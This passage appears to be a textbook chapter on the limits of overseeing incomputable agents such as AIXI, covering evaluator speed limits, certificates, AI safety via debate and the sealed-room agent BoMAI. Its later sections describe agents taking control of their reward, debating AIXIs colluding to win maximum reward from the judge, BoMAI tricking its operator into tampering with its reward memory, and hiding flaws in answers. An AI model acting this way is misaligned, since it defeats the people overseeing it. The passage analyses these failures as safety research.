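Like Katayama's agent, every other computable agent has an environment that defeats it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this to show that no computable agent can learn to act well in every computable environment.

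They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap shrinks to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Their class contains all computable environments without randomness.

For a deterministic computable policy $\pi$, the environment again gives a reward of 1 for each action that differs from $\pi$'s choice and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 0 at every step when it could get 1. The gap is always 1, the largest possible, so $\pi$ is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

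The same trick does not work against an incomputable policy, because the environment would also be incomputable and so outside the class. With the discount $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal. It acts optimally for the first environment that fits the history in a list of all computable environments. At step $t$, it also has a $1/t$ chance of starting to act at random for about $\log t$ steps. This adds up to only roughly a hundred random steps in the first million, but the random stretches keep recurring and getting longer, so the agent eventually discovers any serious error in its model.

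Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI, though incomputable, is not weakly asymptotically optimal, because it sometimes stops exploring. If the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal. With the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, an agent at step 1,000 places half of its remaining weight on rewards from step 2,000 onwards. To find out whether a plan's later rewards make up for low early ones, it may have to follow the plan for as long as it has already run. If it does this repeatedly, the lost reward never becomes negligible.

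How much this matters for real agents depends on whether anything in the world resembles the hostile environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment must be about as complex as the agent and work against this agent in particular, and they think the world is generally not like that. An opponent that is also learning could be an exception. A computable policy may also succeed in a smaller class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could succeed in the full class, but they doubt it.

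Asymptotic optimality is also a poor guarantee of safety. If an agent enters a trap that it can never leave, every policy does equally badly from then on, so the gap between the agent's policy and the best one is zero and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

### From incomputability to cost

The hostile environment predicts the agent by running it, which takes at least as much computing as the agent uses. An overseer with a slower computer may not be able to do this in time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that more time makes more problems solvable. According to their time hierarchy theorem, if $f(n)$ and $g(n)$ are reasonably simple time limits for inputs of length $n$, and $g(n)$ grows faster than $f(n) \log f(n)$, then some yes-or-no problems can be solved within $g(n)$ steps but not within $f(n)$. For example, a computer with $n^3$ steps can solve problems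 that no computer with $n^2$ steps can.

The proof works for agents and evaluators too. Suppose each history contains the code of some evaluator that tries to predict whether the robot will go left or right. The robot runs that evaluator on the current history. If the evaluator predicts "left" in time, the robot goes right, and otherwise it goes left. Every evaluator within the time limit therefore makes a wrong prediction or none at all on histories that contain its own code. The robot needs somewhat more time than the evaluator, because it has to simulate it. (Each evaluator has infinitely many codes, so that on long enough histories the fixed costs of the simulation no longer matter.)

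So a version of the objection also applies to computable agents. If an agent has sufficiently more computing time than its evaluator, the evaluator may be unable to predict its actions. This is a weaker obstacle than incomputability, because the evaluator can buy a faster computer or make the agent wait, neither of which would ever be enough for AIXI. But even an evaluator whose computer is as fast as the agent's may not be able to forecast 1,000 steps in time, because the agent may already have taken them when the forecast is ready.

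The time hierarchy theorem shows only that some agents are this hard to predict. The robot in the proof is built to contradict predictions of what it will do. Other slow agents may be easy to predict with a shortcut, and nobody has shown that predicting AIXItl's actions always takes as long as AIXItl takes to choose them.

### Certificates

An evaluator that cannot find an answer may still be able to check one, if the agent supplies the right evidence. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67} - 1$ is not prime by multiplying $193{,}707{,}721$ by $761{,}838{,}257{,}287$. Finding these factors reportedly took him years, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes. The two factors are a certificate, which is finite evidence that a program can check and that exists only if the claim is true.

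Whenever a program halts, the agent can certify this by naming a number of steps, and the evaluator can check by running the program for that long. But the certificate may be no use to an evaluator with limited time. A five-state program for the simplest kind of Turing machine halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a laptop can confirm almost at once. A six-state program also halts, but only after more steps than anyone could write out in digits. Researchers proved that it halts by analysing its behaviour, and their proof is a much shorter certificate than a full run of the program.

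A true claim that harm never occurs does not always have a certificate. If it did, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for a certificate that it never halts.

Some claims of this kind do have finite proofs. Suppose a robot moves diagonally, one tile at a time, on a floor with black and white tiles like a chessboard. It starts on a white tile, and there is a pit under one of the black ones. A diagonal move always leads to a tile of the same colour, so the robot never falls into the pit. The evaluator only has to check the four possible moves, even if the floor is infinite. An agent with a lot of computing power could search for a much less obvious pattern. A weaker evaluator could then check that the robot starts inside the pattern, that every allowed move stays inside it, and that it contains no harm.

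In other cases, there may be no certificate. For example, if the robot's button starts a search for an odd perfect number, the load may never fall, but there may also be no proof that it won't.

### Two players who name numbers

AIXI's choice does not always have a certificate either, but an ordinary program can judge a claim about it with the help of two players who have opposite interests. Suppose Alice and Bob both have unlimited computing power, and Alice says "AIXI goes left" while Bob denies it. They take turns naming numbers, and then the program checks the result.

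For the versions of AIXI whose policy is $\Delta_3$, three moves are enough. By definition, we can write a $\Delta_3$ claim as "there is an $i$ such that for every $j$ there is a $k$ such that $R(i, j, k)$ holds", where a program can check $R$. Alice names $i$, Bob names $j$, Alice names $k$, and the judge checks $R(i, j, k)$. If the claim is true, some $i$ lets Alice answer every $j$, so she can always win. If it is false, for every $i$ there is a $j$ that she cannot answer, so Bob can always win.

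We can see what the numbers mean by looking at how AIXI compares actions. A program can approximate the total for each action in the expectimax formula from below. Suppose AIXI breaks ties in the order forward, left, right, wait. Alice then has to show that "left" has a higher total than "forward" and at least as high a total as "right" and "wait". The moves are:

1. Alice names a dividing line, say 0.68, and a running time after which the estimate for "left" is above it. She is claiming that the total for "forward" is not above the line.
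2. Bob can name a running time after which the estimate for "forward" is above 0.68 too. Alternatively, he can name a new line, say 0.705, and a running time after which the estimate for "right" or "wait" is above it.
3. If Bob has named a new line, Alice has to name a running time after which the estimate for "left" is also above that line.

The judge runs the approximation for the stated times and checks who was right. If the true totals are 0.65 for "forward", 0.71 for "left" and "right", and 0.20 for "wait", Alice wins, because the estimate for "left" will eventually exceed any number that the estimate for "right" has exceeded. If the total for "left" were only 0.70, Bob would win by naming 0.705. Alice and Bob can settle a tie between "left" and "right" this way, although a program that compares the estimates by itself might switch between the two actions forever.

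Epsilon-optimal versions that are $\Delta_2$ need two moves, and the original discounted version, which is $\Delta_4$, needs four. The number of moves is the same for every history, but the numbers played can be enormous. No computable limit on their size works for every history, because a program could then try every possible game within that limit and work out AIXI's choice, which is impossible.

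So an agent that plays this game through a finite action set would have to spell out its numbers over many steps, and nobody could know in advance how many. The judge would also need to run the approximation for as long as the players specify. This judge is computable, but it may need more time than any real overseer has.

A certificate proves that a claim is true, but Alice's victory shows only that Bob failed to refute her claim, perhaps because he made a mistake or wanted her to win.

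### Debate with a judge who has limited time

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei propose a similar game with realistic limits in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who wins. To estimate how much debate could help, they treat the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

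A judge who answers questions alone can solve the problems in the class P. A judge who checks an answer and evidence supplied by one AI can solve those in NP, which have short certificates. Debate with polynomially many moves and optimal players lets the judge solve those in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how debate helps. Alice says there are 24,739,954,287,740,860 primes below $10^{18}$. The judge could not count them all. If Bob disagrees, Alice can split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about 60 rounds only one number is left. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was wrong, at least one half must be wrong at each stage, so Bob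 can follow the error down to a single number. If her total was right, Alice can give the correct counts at every stage.

Later work has reduced the effort debate requires from the people and systems involved. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how often the judge has to look at the transcript. If efficient debate can settle a question at all, a number of looks proportional to $\log n$ is enough for an input of $n$ bits. For a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) examines forms of debate in which the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if that player also has limited time.

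In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used the same measure to compare alignment proposals. He showed that, under optimal play, some of them could in principle solve every computable problem. Determining AIXI's choice is harder than any computable problem, so methods limited to computable problems cannot do it for every history.

A judge with limited time can also go beyond computable problems, by the theorem MIP* = RE, which Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved in 2020. RE is the class $\Sigma_1$, which includes the halting problem. The judge questions two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, and compares their answers. If a program halts, the players can convince the judge every time, even if the program runs far longer than the judge can wait. If it never halts, they succeed at most half the time whatever they do, so if they pass enough repeated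 tests, the judge can be almost certain that the program halts.

This is of limited use to a safety filter. The players could convince a judge that pressing the button will eventually drop the load, but the filter needs to know that the load will never fall. That is a $\Pi_1$ claim, and no procedure of this kind works for all such claims. The judge also has to be sure that the players cannot communicate, which would be hard to guarantee when both are much cleverer than the judge.

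### Why AIXI would supply honest evidence

All these results assume that the players try to win the game. AIXI tries to maximise its reward, and nothing in its definition makes it provide certificates or argue for the truth. The overseer would have to reward it for providing evidence.

An overseer weaker than AIXI might be able to check its outputs if they come with certificates. Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 for a pair of factors that multiply to the right number. AIXI can then get the reward only by finding the factors or by interfering with how the overseer gives it. The check is reliable whatever AIXI's motives are. But if AIXI can take control of its own reward, it no longer has any reason to send factors.

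Debate depends more heavily on motives. The overseer could use two AIXIs and give a reward of 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. They could not gain by working together within the game, because their rewards always add up to 1. But they might both gain by persuading the judge to give each of them the maximum reward from then on. They might also play badly, since neither AIXI can reliably predict the other.

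BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, has less reason to interfere because its rewards for an episode are final before its answers can affect anything outside the room. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes its actions as short texts on a screen, which the operator reads and rewards. Actions, observations and rewards come from finite sets, and each episode has a fixed number of steps.

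The argument from the sealed room has a gap. The computer stores past rewards in its memory, and BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored there. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief predicts the same rewards as the correct one, so experience cannot correct it.

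Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that favors models that need little memory during an episode. The room can be in only finitely many configurations, so a model needs a limited amount of memory to predict what happens there during an episode. BoMAI's models may use unlimited memory between episodes, but a model that uses $\ell$ memory cells during an episode gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model in which rewards depend on how the outside world responds to the current episode's actions has to keep track of the outside world as well, which should take more cells. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 50 extra cells starts with about $10^{15}$ times less weight than one that doesn't.

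Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate model with such a dependence uses more memory during episodes than the true model. They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models permanently approaches 1. They prove nothing about how long this takes, and argue only informally that BoMAI would be harmless until then. A smaller $\beta$ also gives the true model less initial weight, which weakens their bound on how much BoMAI needs to learn from its human mentor.

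The evidence for the assumption is limited. It comes from a study of programs that had scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks. The study found that these programs used more memory in larger environments.

This argument holds even if the evaluator cannot keep up with the agent or predict its answers, but it does not ensure that BoMAI is honest. An operator who asks for the solution to a problem rewards whatever they find convincing, so BoMAI has a reason to give the correct answer only if the operator can recognise one. Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy inspired by debate. After BoMAI proposes a solution, the operators start a new episode and ask for the best argument that the solution will fail. BoMAI gains nothing by protecting its earlier answer, because it has already received the reward for that answer. AIXI with a lifetime covering both episodes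 could have a reason to hide a flaw in its answer, if the operators would reduce its reward on discovering the flaw.
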